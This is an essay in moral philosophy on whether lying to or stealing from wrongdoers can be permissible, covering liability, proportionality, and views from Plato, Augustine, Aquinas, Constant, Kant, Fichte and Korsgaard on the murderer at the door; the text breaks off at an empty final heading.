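# Lying to and Stealing from Wrongdoers: When, If Ever, It Is Permissible

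## What is being asked, and which ideas does the answer need?

Nearly every moral tradition condemns lying and stealing, but many people make an exception when the person being lied to or stolen from is doing harm. Someone who would never cheat a neighbour may see nothing wrong with misleading a kidnapper or keeping money that a swindler left lying about. Philosophers have argued over this exception since at least the fourth century BC, and the debate draws on work on the ethics of lying, self-defence and property.

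Four cases give an idea of how varied the exception is:

- A murderer comes to the door and asks where your friend is hiding. Your friend is upstairs, and you could say that he left an hour ago.
- A fraudster telephones you, claims to work for your bank and asks for your card details. You could read out a false number and keep him talking.
- An employer withholds a month's wages from a worker who has earned them. The worker has a key to the storeroom.
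- A lender has cheated thousands of borrowers and gone unpunished. A clerk could move some of the lender's money without anyone noticing.

A person can accept the lie to the murderer and still balk at the clerk's transfer. Explaining why takes some vocabulary.

### Lies, deception and theft

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes false and presents as true, usually to make someone believe it. The traditional definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is similar but always requires the speaker to intend to be believed. The definition here says "usually" because some philosophers think that a person can lie without hoping to deceive anyone. One of their examples is a witness who testifies falsely because he fears the defendant but does not intend anyone in court to believe him.

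Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether the statement is true. The encyclopedia illustrates this with *The Wall*, Jean-Paul Sartre's story of the Spanish Civil War. A prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his Fascist guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the man is with his cousins. The guards find the comrade in the cemetery and arrest him. On the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied even though what he said was true.

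Deception is broader than lying, since it covers any way of intentionally causing a false belief. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She had a date with him last night, but she answers, truthfully, that he has been ill for a fortnight. She has not lied, and neither has someone who wears a police uniform to pass as an officer. The householder facing the murderer could also say something true but misleading. Philosophers disagree about whether that would be any better than lying.

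Theft is taking another person's property without consent and without a right to it. *Stealing*, a textbook chapter from Open Book Publishers, starts with a simpler definition, taking another person's property without consent, and applies it to difficult cases. In one, a taxpayer refuses to hand over what he legally owes. The chapter leaves open whether he has stolen, even though he has taken nothing from anyone. The unpaid wages raise the same question. If keeping money one owes can be stealing, the employer is a thief before the worker takes anything. On a stricter definition, he is only a debtor who refuses to pay, and everything in the storeroom still belongs to him.

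A wrongdoer is a person or institution that has done, is doing or is about to do unjustified harm. The word "unjustified" leaves out, for instance, a bailiff who collects a lawful debt.

### Preventing, recovering and punishing

The murderer has yet to do his harm, while the fraudster is doing his now. The employer's harm began on payday and continues for as long as he keeps the wages. The lender has stopped cheating his borrowers, although they may still be bearing the losses.

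Timing matters because it determines what a lie or theft could achieve. Someone who lies to the murderer aims to prevent a death, and once the friend is safe, the reason for lying is gone. A worker who takes goods worth a month's unpaid wages aims to recover what she is owed. The debt limits how much she may take, and because the claim is hers, a passer-by could not act on it for his own benefit. A clerk who takes the lender's money because the lender deserves to lose it aims to punish him. That need not prevent anything, and if the clerk keeps the money, no borrower recovers any of it. Punishment also seems to require a judge and a procedure, unlike misdirecting a killer.

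Prevention provides little justification for harming a wrongdoer once the harm is complete, as a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) shows. A man has slowly poisoned his victim, who has now swallowed a fatal dose that has no antidote. Because killing the poisoner would save nobody, several theories of self-defence imply that he is not open to defensive killing, although others imply that he is. The unpunished lender looks more like the poisoner than like the murderer at the door, with the large difference that money can go back to the people who lost it.

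### How a forbidden act could be permissible

A constraint is a moral bar on doing something to a person even when doing it would have better results. The textbook chapter on stealing illustrates what is at stake with the case of Imogen, who breaks into a millionaire's mansion and takes £10,000 worth of property to save a football club's youth programme, which gives pleasure to hundreds of children. If the goods meant little to the millionaire, the theft may produce more pleasure than pain. That balance is central for a consequentialist, who thinks that only the value of outcomes determines what is right. A deontological view includes constraints, so it holds that Imogen should leave the goods alone even if taking them would have better results.

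The millionaire has done nothing wrong. If we replace him with the cheating lender, the dispute is over whether the constraint still protects the lender. A deontologist who thinks it does not can argue for this in three ways.

She can argue that the target lacks the right which the act would normally violate. Philosophers call this liability, meaning that the target can be harmed in a certain way without being wronged. In the encyclopedia's example, a man tries to kill another out of jealousy, and the victim can survive only by killing him with a grenade. Killing the attacker costs one life and saves one, so the greater good doesn't explain why it is permissible. It is permissible because the attacker has no right against being killed in these circumstances. He cannot complain or claim compensation, and he may not fight back. On the most common account he forfeited the right through his own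 conduct, though some philosophers think that nobody's right ever covered such circumstances. Philosophers also disagree about whether liability requires blame, responsibility, or merely posing a threat. In the case of the murderer at the door, the claim would be that he has no right to a truthful answer about your friend.

Alternatively, she can argue that the right is still there but something weightier overrides it. This is a lesser-evil justification, and the standard example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one workman. Because the workman has forfeited nothing, the good has to exceed the harm by a wide margin, and many people think that those who suffer such harms have a claim to compensation. Lies can be justified this way too. If an honest neighbour would tell the murderer where your friend is, and you can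 prevent this only by lying to the neighbour as well, that lie seems justified. But the neighbour has done nothing to lose her claim to the truth, so afterwards you would owe her at least an explanation.

Which of these applies makes a large difference to the clerk's case. If the lender has lost his right to the money, a modest good may be enough to justify taking it, and nobody need pay him back. If he keeps the right, the good must be much greater, though how much greater is a hard question, and a debt to him may remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-defence also describes combined justifications, in which liability justifies part of a harm and the lesser evil justifies the rest. In that case, the lender might be liable to lose what he took from his borrowers, while taking more would require something like an emergency.

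The last possibility is to deny that the act is a lie or a theft. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, held that a lie in the strict sense violates the hearer's right to judge freely, and that a person can lose this right when an innocent life is at stake. A falsehood told to the murderer is then not a lie. The American philosopher Alan Donagan reached the same conclusion by a different route. He held that only someone who speaks freely can lie, and a person under a murderer's threat does not speak freely. By his definition, the person who strings the fraudster along is still lying, since she could hang up.

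Critics such as Sissela Bok reply that these definitions are too narrow, since one can lie to a murderer, whether or not one should. Others complain that relabelling lets people escape criticism they may deserve. The critics seem right about lying. Grotius has to show that the murderer has lost a right, and once he has shown that, the murderer's liability justifies the falsehood without changing what "lie" means. Redefinition is more natural with theft. A woman who wheels her bicycle out of the thief's yard steals nothing, because it is hers. The worker in the storeroom has a weaker case, because the goods on the shelves are not her wages, and she and her employer would dispute whether a debt gives her any right to them.

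### Necessity and proportionality

A wrongdoer who has lost some rights keeps others, and two conditions limit what people may do to him. Necessity requires that no less harmful means would achieve the justified aim. If a victim can stop a lethal attack by breaking the attacker's arm, killing him is wrong. Proportionality requires that the harm done not be excessive relative to the harm prevented. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and Victoria can avoid the slap only by killing Angela with a flamethrower. Killing Angela would meet the necessity condition but would be disproportionate, so Victoria must take the slap.

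The lie to the fraudster is clearly proportionate, since a false card number barely harms him. It is harder to show that the lie is necessary, because hanging up would protect you just as well. Anyone defending the lie therefore has to name some other aim, most plausibly keeping him away from the next person on his list.

Proportionality is also much stricter when the harm falls on someone other than the wrongdoer. A defender may do more harm to an attacker than the attacker threatens, but may harm a bystander in the process only if the good achieved considerably exceeds that harm. If the clerk takes so much that the lender cannot pay his cleaners, the cleaners count as bystanders.

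### Xenophon and Plato on deceiving enemies

Socrates asks the questions in two of the oldest discussions. In Xenophon's *Memorabilia*, he questions Euthydemus, a young man confident that he understands justice. Socrates proposes sorting just and unjust acts into two columns, and Euthydemus lists lying, deceit, doing mischief and selling people into slavery as unjust. Socrates then describes a general who enslaves an unjust and hostile city, deceives the enemy in war, and steals and plunders their goods. Euthydemus calls all of this just and explains that he had been thinking only of acts done to friends.

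That is an early form of the popular belief, but the passage supports it less than it seems to. Socrates goes on to give examples of lies to friends that also seem just: a general cheers his army with false news of reinforcements, and a father gets his son to take medicine by calling it food. By the end, Euthydemus says he has lost all confidence in his answers. Socrates is trying to undermine the young man's certainty, and does not defend the claim about enemies. The city is also both unjust and at war with the general, so we cannot tell from the example whether its injustice or the war justifies what he does. And Euthydemus approves of enslaving the city as readily as plundering it, so a modern reader should be wary of his agreement.

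A different worry is that an exception can be correct and still be dangerous to teach, because people who learn it may not keep within its limits. In Xenophon's *Cyropaedia*, an account of the Persian king Cyrus, the young Cyrus asks his father how to get the better of an enemy. His father replies that he must become a deceiver, a thief and a robber, and at the same time the most righteous man in the world. Cyrus asks why his elders taught him the opposite as a boy. His father says that a teacher once taught boys when to lie and cheat and when not to, and let them practise on one another. Some became skilled at it and went on to cheat their friends. The Persians then made a law that children should learn simply to tell the truth, and taught them the lawful tricks of war only when they were older. The story is hardly evidence about children, but the worry is serious.

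Plato, in *Republic*, comes at the matter through a definition. An elderly man, Cephalus, suggests that justice is telling the truth and returning what one has received. Socrates answers with a friend who lends you weapons, goes mad and asks for them back. You should not return them, nor tell him the whole truth. Cephalus's son Polemarchus then proposes that justice means doing good to friends and harm to enemies, which was a commonplace of Greek morality. ("Justice" is a narrow translation. As McAleer, in *Fathers and Sons*, explains, the Greek word is broader than the English one, and he often puts "right" in its place.)

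Socrates replies by getting Polemarchus to agree that whoever is good at guarding money is also good at stealing it, so justice turns out to be a kind of stealing to help friends and harm enemies. This is partly a joke, and Polemarchus admits that he no longer knows what he meant. More seriously, Socrates points out that people misjudge one another, so those who harm their supposed enemies will sometimes harm good people. Polemarchus then redefines an enemy as someone who both seems bad and is bad. Socrates answers that harming a horse makes it worse as a horse, and harming a person makes him worse in the excellence proper to humans, which is justice. A just person cannot make someone else unjust by being just, so Socrates concludes that "in no case is it just to harm anyone."

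The argument uses "harm" in a special sense, so its conclusion rejects Euthydemus's answer less flatly than it seems to. Paul Shorey remarks in the notes to his translation that the conclusion assumes nothing really harms a man except making him less just, wise or good. A lie that sends the murderer down the wrong street need not do that, and it may even keep him from becoming a killer. Later in the same work, Plato has Socrates allow that a spoken lie can be useful against enemies, or to stop a friend who is about to do some harm in a fit of madness. The point about mistakes from the exchange with Polemarchus still stands, as does the doubt about whether a good person could ever aim to make an enemy worse off for its own sake.

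### Why "two wrongs don't make a right" does not settle it

People often answer talk of exceptions with the proverb "two wrongs don't make a right", and logic teachers list its opposite as a fallacy. Texas State University's *Two Wrongs* gives the example of a driver who tailgates a woman because she cut him off. But anyone who quotes the proverb against lying to a murderer has already assumed that the lie is a wrong, which is the point in dispute.

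The philosopher Gregory Kavka argues in *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right* that an act can't be right if it is wrong all things considered, but that one can hold without contradiction that an otherwise wrong act is permissible as a response to someone else's act of the same kind. For example, society deprives kidnappers of their liberty, and few object. Kavka also describes two rivals in a stalled lift, each pointing a loaded gun at the other. Pointing a gun at someone is normally wrong, but here it is a reasonable means of self-defence for each man because the other is doing the same.

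He thought this excused little. He distinguished defensive rule-breaking, where people try to avoid losing out to others who cheat, from offensive rule-breaking, where they try to gain an advantage over people who comply. Even defensive rule-breaking is much harder to justify when innocent third parties would suffer for it. The clerk who pockets the lender's money has no defensive claim, since the lender never threatened him.

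Groarke argues in *When Two Wrongs Make A Right* that pointing to someone else's wrong can justify an act only if the act tries to remove or reduce the unjust effects of that wrong, and only if no morally preferable response exists. A government that answers a charge of torture by pointing to its accuser's prisons fails this test, because its own torture does not help the people held in them. The lie to the murderer passes. Groarke credits that example to the *Republic*, but there the person who should not be told the truth is a friend who has gone mad. The clerk fails if he keeps the money. If he returns it to the borrowers, he meets the first condition, and whether he meets the second depends on whether a lawsuit or a complaint to a regulator would have been a better response. Groarke leaves the ranking of responses to moral philosophy, so his test can rule out a bad excuse but does not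 show that the clerk's transfer is right.

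## Must even a murderer be told the truth?

Some theologians and philosophers hold that lying is always wrong, no matter who hears the lie or what depends on it. On their view, you may not tell the murderer that your friend left an hour ago, even to save your friend's life. The arguments for this view are better than its reputation suggests, though most people find it impossible to accept. Some of them are stronger objections to the planned deceptions of spies and investigators than to a lie told by a frightened householder.

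### Augustine on lying to catch liars

The Priscillianists were a Christian sect in Spain that thought it right to hide their beliefs by lying, even under oath. Some Catholics wanted to expose them by posing as Priscillianists. In about 420, Augustine wrote *To Consentius, Against Lying* to talk a Catholic correspondent out of the idea.

Augustine thought the plan would defeat itself. Catholics wanted to find the Priscillianists partly to stop them lying, but a man caught with a lie learns that Catholics approve of lying in a good cause. He would also have little reason to believe his new teachers, who might still be lying to him. And the spy could do more harm than the people he was hunting, because posing as a Priscillianist meant praising heresy, perhaps to someone who was still undecided. A Priscillianist posing as a Catholic had to recite Catholic doctrine, which Augustine thought did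 his listeners no harm.

A careful investigator might avoid these problems, but Augustine would still have objected, because he thought some acts are wrong whatever their purpose. Suppose a Priscillianist woman offers to reveal the sect's hiding places to a Catholic man if he will sleep with her. Augustine expects his readers to agree that the man must refuse, and asks why he may then lie to get the same information. He takes the same view of robbing the rich to give to the poor, and of forging a will so that the money feeds the hungry. He grants that a man who steals out of pity is less bad than one who steals out of greed, but thinks both sin.

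These examples show that a good aim doesn't excuse everything, but they leave open whether it can excuse a lie to a wrongdoer. The rich man in Augustine's example has done nothing to lose his claim to his property, so he resembles Imogen's millionaire more than the cheating lender.

Augustine's argument about threats is better. If we may commit a small sin whenever it would prevent someone else's bigger one, then anyone wicked enough can make us do whatever he likes by threatening something worse. Augustine's example is Lot, who offered his daughters to a mob in Sodom to stop it from raping his guests. In Augustine's view, Lot was too frightened to see what he was doing, and each of us must answer for our own sins before we worry about other people's. This seems right about Lot. But Lot's daughters were innocent, and a person can refuse to sacrifice them while still being willing to lie to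 the mob.

Augustine admits that cases that seem to justify lying often overcome him. In one, a gravely ill man asks whether his only son is alive, when the son is dead and the news would kill the father. Augustine answers partly that permitting one lie leads by small steps to worse ones, and finally to perjury. He also has to explain why God rewarded Rahab, the prostitute of Jericho who hid two Israelite spies and lied to the men looking for them. He says God rewarded her mercy and overlooked the lie. He adds that she could have told the searchers that she knew where the spies were and would not betray them, and that God could have protected everyone without her help. Readers who don't expect God to intervene will want to know whether refusing to answer would have protected the spies.

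### Aquinas on speech and ambushes

Aquinas came to the same conclusion in the thirteenth century, in *Summa Theologiae*, but he based it on what speech is for. In the question on *Lying*, he reasons that words are by nature signs of thoughts, so it is unnatural to use them to signify what one does not have in mind. The fault lies in saying something other than what one thinks, and an intention to deceive completes a lie but isn't what makes it one.

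If the fault lies wholly in the speaker, nothing the murderer has done or forfeited can remove it. Aquinas considers the objection that we may lie to prevent a murder, since a surgeon may cut off a limb to save a body and a false belief is a much smaller evil than a death. He answers that we may not use something disordered in itself to protect others from harm, just as we may not steal to give alms (except perhaps in extreme need). He does think that a lie is less sinful the greater the good it aims at, so a lie to save a life is less serious than one to save money, and both are much less serious than a lie meant to hurt someone.

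Aquinas's argument is weakest in the step from "unnatural" to "wrong". People walk on their hands and hold doors open with books, and nobody thinks this is wrong. Aquinas needs a reason why misusing speech is so much worse that we must not do it even to save a life. The most obvious reason is that other people rely on what we say, but then it matters who is relying on it and what for, so the murderer's plans become relevant again.

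Aquinas did allow people to hide the truth. In his discussion of war, he says a commander may never tell the enemy something false or break a promise to them, but may conceal his plans. An ambush is lawful because it is a kind of concealment. By this rule, Xenophon's general could hide his army behind a hill but could not send the enemy a false message.

This distinction is hard to maintain. Aquinas counts any sign as a word, so a person who nods falsely has lied. The ambush he cites with approval is Joshua's at Ai, where, in the biblical account, part of the army ran away as if beaten to draw the defenders out. A pretended retreat seems to convey a falsehood about as clearly as a nod does.

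### What the householder may do instead

Absolutists about lying think that you must protect your friend without lying, and over the centuries they have proposed several ways to do so.

You could refuse to answer. In an earlier treatise on lying, Augustine praised Firmus, a bishop of Thagaste, who told the emperor's officers that he would neither lie nor betray the man he was hiding. He held out under torture, and the emperor was so impressed that he pardoned the fugitive. But Augustine also saw that refusing can give the answer away. If the pursuer asks whether the man is in this particular house, an honest person with nobody to hide would say no, so a refusal suggests that he is there. Augustine recommended saying "I know where he is, but I will never show", in the hope that the pursuer would stop asking about the house and press you to reveal the place instead. That takes courage and might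 gain some time, but the pursuer can still search the house.

In the version that Immanuel Kant later discussed, you don't even have this option. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, explains that the assailant threatens to kill the householder too unless he answers yes or no. Timmermann adds that neither Kant nor his opponent mentions a door. People often left their houses unlocked then, and the friend has burst in with the murderer close behind, so there is no time to bar the way.

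You could also say something true but misleading. Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop of Alexandria, was fleeing up the Nile when he turned his boat round and sailed back towards his pursuers. When they asked whether anyone had seen Athanasius, his companions answered truthfully that he was not far off, and the pursuers hurried on. Misleading the murderer this way is much harder if he demands a yes or a no. Timmermann reports that the eighteenth-century theologian Johann David Michaelis advised telling the truth because the murderer would take it for a lie, but if the murderer believed you, your friend could die.

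The last method is mental reservation, in which a speaker says something that would be false on its own and silently adds words that make it true. You say "He is not here" and silently add "for you to kill." The sixteenth-century Spanish theologian Martín de Azpilcueta, known as Navarrus, defended this on the ground that God hears the whole sentence. It would save your friend as well as a lie would, because the murderer hears the same words. For the same reason, it is very hard to see why it is morally better than a lie. Anybody could turn any falsehood into a truth this way, and Pope Innocent XI condemned the practice in 1679.

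Catholic moralists continued to defend a milder form, in which the double meaning must lie in the words or the circumstances, so that an alert listener could catch it. Alphonsus Liguori argued in the eighteenth century that someone who speaks this way does not deceive his neighbour but only allows him to deceive himself. His argument is unconvincing in the case of Athanasius's companions, who chose their words so that the pursuers would row past. Some earlier moralists were less strict. Raymond of Peñafort, a thirteenth-century canon lawyer, thought that a householder could refuse to answer, equivocate or, if his conscience told him to, simply say that the man was not there.

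The permitted methods, then, don't reliably save the friend. Refusing to answer works only if the murderer is patient, and evasion works only if he is careless. Strict mental reservation is reliable only because it is effectively a lie.

### Does the murderer have a right to the truth?

A simpler view is that you owe the murderer nothing. The Priscillianists held a crude version of this view. They read the biblical command to speak truth with one's neighbour as covering only fellow believers, which let them lie to everyone else. Augustine replied that we should count every person as a neighbour. His reply is a useful warning, since a group that decides for itself who deserves honesty may decide that very few people do.

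Grotius improved on this by making the exception depend on a right that the hearer can lose, not on which group he belongs to. He still thought promises and oaths bind us even when we make them to an enemy, so his exception covered false statements but not broken agreements.

The Swiss-French writer Benjamin Constant gave the idea its best-known form in 1797. In a passage quoted by Varden (2010), he argued that a duty in one person corresponds to a right in another, so we have a duty to tell the truth only to someone who has a right to it. And "no one has a right to a truth that harms others." Constant added that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would make society impossible, and that "a German philosopher" had gone so far as to call it a crime to lie to a murderer about a friend hiding in one's house.

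Constant's principle that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others is too broad. A witness whose honest evidence sends a robber to prison tells a truth that harms the robber, but the jury surely has a right to hear it. Constant needs to say that nobody has a right to a truth that he will use to harm others unjustly. This change makes his view much more plausible and close to Grotius's, though somebody still has to judge which harms are unjust.

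Constant had seen how much could depend on that judgement. Wood (2011), in *Kant and the right to lie reviewed essay*, draws on the historian Stephen Holmes to connect the argument with the French Revolution, when police officers were not always easy to tell from murderers and an honest answer could send a friend to the guillotine.

### Kant's reply

Kant accepted that he was the German philosopher Constant meant, although he had not published any such view before. Timmermann thinks that Constant and his translator had no warrant for attributing it to him. Timmermann traces the example back to the Hebrew Bible and Xenophon. By 1797 it was a stock exercise in academic debates and had even reached children's literature. In a story of 1792, a captain with a drawn sword bursts in looking for a servant who he thinks has stolen his dog, while the servant hides in a wardrobe. An anonymous follower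 of Kant had already argued that one must lie in such a case.

Kant disagreed, in an essay called *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy*. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can have a "right to the truth", because what is true doesn't depend on anyone's will. The question is about truthfulness, which means saying what you believe.
2. Suppose that you cannot avoid answering yes or no. If you lie, you do no wrong to the murderer, who is unjustly forcing you to speak.
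3. You still do wrong to humanity in general. You do what you can to bring it about that people do not believe declarations, and then all rights based on contracts lose their force.
4. Truthfulness is therefore a duty to everyone, whoever happens to be asking. Even one exception would make the law of contract uncertain and useless.
5. If you lie, you answer for whatever follows, however unforeseeable. Your friend may have slipped out without your knowing. If the murderer believes you, leaves and meets him in the street, a court may prosecute you as the author of your friend's death. If you tell the truth and the murderer finds him, the law has nothing against you.

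In the second step, Kant concedes to Constant that the murderer has no complaint, but still thinks that the lie is wrong. If both can be true, then showing that a wrongdoer has forfeited his claim to the truth is not enough to show that we may lie to him, because someone else may have a claim. Wood makes the same point with torture. A torturer captured by his enemies may be in no position to complain if they torture him, but it might still be wrong of them. Anyone who relies on forfeiture has to deal with this, whatever they think of the rest of the essay.

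The rest of the essay is weaker. Timmermann calls the contract argument "woefully inadequate" and says it wasn't Kant's own, since Michaelis had presented it in 1750. One lie to a murderer will not make anyone doubt a lease or a loan. Neither would a public rule permitting such lies, because it would rarely apply to people signing contracts.

Wood gives the best defence of Kant's claim. He argues that "declaration" is a technical term for Kant, meaning a statement that others are entitled to rely on, such as testimony under oath or a warranty in a contract. On this reading, Kant's claim is about what a system of law requires, not about the effects of one lie. Wood imagines a witness who takes the oath but reserves the right to lie whenever the trial reminds him enough of the murderer's question. No jury should believe such a witness. Wood thinks that you should answer truthfully in court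 even if your answer will help to convict an innocent friend, unless the trial is a sham. That is hard to accept, but it is a respectable view about courts. It doesn't show that you must tell the murderer the truth, because he is not entitled to rely on anything you tell him. Wood more or less agrees, since he doubts that a murderer could ever be in a position to demand a declaration.

In the fifth step, Kant holds the liar responsible for a result that nobody could have predicted but excuses the truth-teller for one that anybody could have. A lie sometimes leads a killer to his victim, as in Sartre's story about the cemetery, but a truthful answer will do so far more often, and you know this when you give it.

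Kant had not always been so strict. According to Timmermann, he held in the 1770s that lying breaks a tacit agreement to exchange information, which allowed for falsehoods that were not lies. By the 1790s he based truthfulness mainly on a duty to oneself that had no exceptions. His 1797 argument differs from both because it belongs to the philosophy of law. Wood quotes lectures in which Kant allowed a person to give a false answer to an enemy who takes him by the throat and demands to know where his money is.

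Wood thinks the lectures can soften the essay's position to some extent, because he takes Kant to be discussing an answer that is unavoidable but not extorted. This is hard to reconcile with the essay, where Kant speaks of someone who "unjustly compels" the householder to answer. If compulsion were enough for an exception, Kant's own example would be one. Sánchez Polo (2026), in *Between formal wrongs and fatal truths*, a review of Timmermann's book on the essay, notes that by 1797 Kant had given up the old distinction between lies and other falsehoods. So Kant seems to have changed his mind, and his earlier view seems to be the better one.

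### A theory of law, and the Nazi officer

Varden thinks Kant's essay is about how the courts of a just state should treat someone who has lied, or told the truth, to a would-be criminal. On her reading, readers have been wrong to treat it as an account of what a good person would do.

In Kant's theory of law, words alone rarely deprive anyone of anything, because the hearer is free not to believe them. A lie therefore violates a particular person's rights only in special cases, such as defamation or contract fraud. Lying to the murderer is a "formal" wrong, meaning a wrong against the conditions that make lawful dealings possible, and is not normally a crime in itself. On Varden's reading, Kant mainly wants to protect the householder who tells the truth. If the law required him to lie, any fugitive who ran into his house could force him to take on a dangerous man. A householder who decides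 on his own to lie has chosen to get involved, and he bears the risk if his plan goes wrong.

Varden works through some variations:

- Your friend asks whether you will lie for her, and you say yes without meaning it. If you then tell the murderer where she is, you are an accomplice.
- You mean it when you promise, but lose your nerve when you see the murderer. The law should not punish you.
- You both agree on the lie, you tell it, and your friend runs out of the house anyway. The risk is hers.

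Much of this is sensible as a view about punishment. Few people would want to prosecute a terrified householder for failing to lie. But it is still odd to prosecute a rescuer whose lie goes wrong through bad luck. Varden may well be right about the essay's purpose, but the legal reading doesn't give the householder permission to lie. As Sánchez Polo explains, Kant thought that a kind lie was always ethically wrong, even where the law should not punish it.

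She also considers the version that troubles people most, in which a Nazi officer asks about the Jews hidden in a house. This case looks worse for Kant than the original, because his theory would give the officer a stronger claim to the truth than a private murderer has. Officials act on everyone's behalf, according to Kant's theory, so a lie to one of them wrongs everyone and is a punishable offence.

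Varden answers that the officer did not represent a public authority. The regime stripped large groups of people of their rights, including rights over their own bodies, and so was what Kant called "barbarism", power without law or freedom. Nobody had a duty to be truthful to its agents, and those who lied to them or fought them did not wrong them. She adds that the resisters still did wrong in general, by acting violently where no lawful action was possible, and that this helps to explain why so many of them suffered from depression and nervous disorders later in life. Their suffering is weak evidence that they did wrong, since a careful driver who hits a child may also suffer for years without having done anything wrong.

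Varden's argument for lying to the officer depends on the collapse of lawful government and has little to do with how wicked the officer is. Awkwardly, this means that lying to protect someone from the Nazis wrongs nobody in particular and breaks no duty to an authority, while lying to protect someone from an ordinary killer in a decent country is, in Kant's view, wrong. Nisenbaum (2025), in *Getting at the Root of Evil*, similarly objects that the murderer too is attacking the conditions of lawful life, which Kant never takes into account. She argues that Kant's essay leaves us "powerless in the face of evil" whether we read it as ethics or as law.

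Nisenbaum prefers an answer that Johann Gottlieb Fichte gave in 1798, independently of Kant. Fichte also rejected the lie, but he thought you could refuse to lie without betraying the victim. He said you should tell the pursuer that you owe him no answer, that he seems to intend something evil, and that he should give it up of his own free will. If he does not, you must defend his victim at the risk of your life. Fichte suspected that philosophers who saw no way out except lying were mostly worried about their own safety. He based his advice on the view that people do evil because they fail to reflect, and that we have a duty to help them reflect, which we cannot do by lying to them.

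There is something admirable in this, and it takes the victim's side better than Kant does. Nisenbaum concedes that it can look hopelessly naive when the pursuer is a Nazi officer. She defends the diagnosis behind it by comparing it with Hannah Arendt's account of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust whom Arendt saw as unable to think. But even if thoughtlessness explains a good deal of evil, a man who hasn't thought for years is unlikely to start because a householder asks him to. If the appeal fails, the friend upstairs will be the first to suffer. Other philosophers in Kant's tradition, among them Christine Korsgaard and Seana Shiffrin, have looked instead for a way to permit the lie.

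### Live Action and the undercover sting

In 2011 Catholic philosophers repeated Augustine's argument with Consentius after Live Action, an American anti-abortion group, sent actors with a hidden camera into clinics run by Planned Parenthood. The actors posed as people involved in prostitution who wanted services for under-age girls, and the group published the recordings. The philosophers mostly shared Live Action's view of abortion, so they could concentrate on the lying.

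Christopher Tollefsen argued that the actors had lied and that lying is always wrong. Like Augustine and Aquinas, he thought a liar damages his own integrity by saying what he believes is false. He also thought the actors had failed to show the clinic staff the love they owed them, whatever the staff were doing. He accepted that his view also rules out lying to Nazis.

Christopher Kaczor defended the stings, arguing that undercover police work and espionage depend on the same methods, and that an absolutist has to condemn those too or explain how they differ. Peter Kreeft appealed to moral common sense. He argued that people who hid Jews and deceived the Nazis about it did right, and that we can be more certain of that than of any philosophical theory that implies otherwise.

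The Catholic Church has changed its official definition of lying. The first edition of the *Catechism of the Catholic Church* defined it as leading into error someone "who has the right to know the truth", which is close to Grotius and Constant. The 1997 revision removed those words. That favours Tollefsen's side, although it doesn't explain why every false statement should be wrong.

Kreeft seems right that absolutism gives the wrong answer about the people who hid Jews. If a theory implies that they should have told the truth, or relied on an evasion that might fail, we have better reason to doubt the theory than to blame them. But their case does not show that the stings were permissible. The householder lies because an armed man demands an answer and will kill if he gets a true one. The actors went looking for people to deceive, nobody was forcing them to speak, and they could have stopped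 at any time without giving anyone away. They were also lying to find out whether particular members of staff would do wrong, so some of the people they lied to might have turned out to be innocent.

Augustine's practical worries also apply much more to the stings than to the householder. A murderer lied to about his victim learns nothing new about whom to trust, but an organisation that makes a policy of lying to expose its opponents gives everyone, including its own supporters, reason to wonder when else it would lie. Police forces face the same problem. A defender of undercover work therefore has to show that the wrongdoing is serious, that there are good grounds for suspecting these particular people, and that honest investigation would not have uncovered the wrongdoing.

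## Does respect for persons allow a lie to a deceiver?

Christine Korsgaard thinks that you may lie to the murderer and that Kant's own principles help to explain why. If Timmermann is right that the 1797 essay belongs to the philosophy of law, we still need to ask what Kant's ethics implies. In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard (1986) applies two of Kant's ethical tests to the lie and gets a different answer from each.

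### If everyone told the lie

Kant's Formula of Universal Law requires us to act only on a maxim that we could will as a law for everyone. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, including the action, its circumstances and its purpose. Korsgaard interprets the formula as a test of whether an action would still achieve its purpose if everyone used it for that purpose. Kant's example is borrowing money on a false promise to repay. If everyone who was short of cash did this, lenders wouldn't believe the promises, so nobody would get money by making them.

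Most lies fail the test of whether everyone could act the same way, because they work only when people usually tell the truth. The lie to the murderer seems to fail it too, since no murderer would believe what he heard if everyone lied to murderers.

Korsgaard replies that a murderer who asks you questions must assume you don't know what he is up to. Even if everyone lies to murderers and he knows it, he will still believe you, because he thinks you have taken him for an ordinary visitor. You could even announce that you would mislead any murderer who came to your door, and your lie would still work on one who thought you hadn't recognised him.

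The murderer might just ask whether your friend is home, without saying why. Korsgaard counts this as deception too, if he is relying on you to assume an innocent reason. In her view, people rarely ask each other for anything but the time or directions without explaining why they want to know. If unexplained questions were common, refusing to answer them would be normal and would give nothing away, so you wouldn't need to lie.

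She concludes that the deceiver has put himself in a "morally unprotected position". The fraudster on the telephone is an even clearer example than the murderer. Even if everyone who recognised a fraudster read out a false card number, he would write yours down, because he thinks you believe he works for your bank.

### Why nobody can agree to be deceived

Kant's Formula of Humanity forbids treating a person merely as a means. According to Korsgaard, you treat someone merely as a means if she could not possibly agree to what you are doing to her, whether or not she would mind it. If a thief takes something you were about to give him, you may not be annoyed, but he still gave you no chance to agree. To agree to something, a person has to know what is going on, which deception prevents, and have some power over it, which coercion prevents.

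Suppose a friend asks you for a loan and promises to repay it next week. You know he won't, but you want him to have the money, so you hand it over. Korsgaard says you have given him a present while pretending to accept his promise, because nobody can accept a promise she knows to be false.

Every lie fails this test, because the murderer can't agree to be deceived any more than an honest neighbour can. Korsgaard finds in Kant a duty to treat other people as capable of reasoning, and she says that nobody can forfeit the claim to be treated this way. On this reading, you may argue with a man you think is about to do something wrong, but you may not trick or force him.

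This gives Kant a better objection to the lie than the damage it does to contracts. On this test, the lie wrongs the murderer himself by manipulating his mind, whereas in the 1797 essay he has no complaint. The test also helps make sense of Kant's claim that a liar is responsible for whatever follows, because a liar tries to control what the listener does next instead of leaving it to him. But this does not excuse a householder who tells a killer that his victim is upstairs. Korsgaard herself thinks it "grotesque" to say that the householder has done his part by telling the truth.

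### An ideal and a minimum

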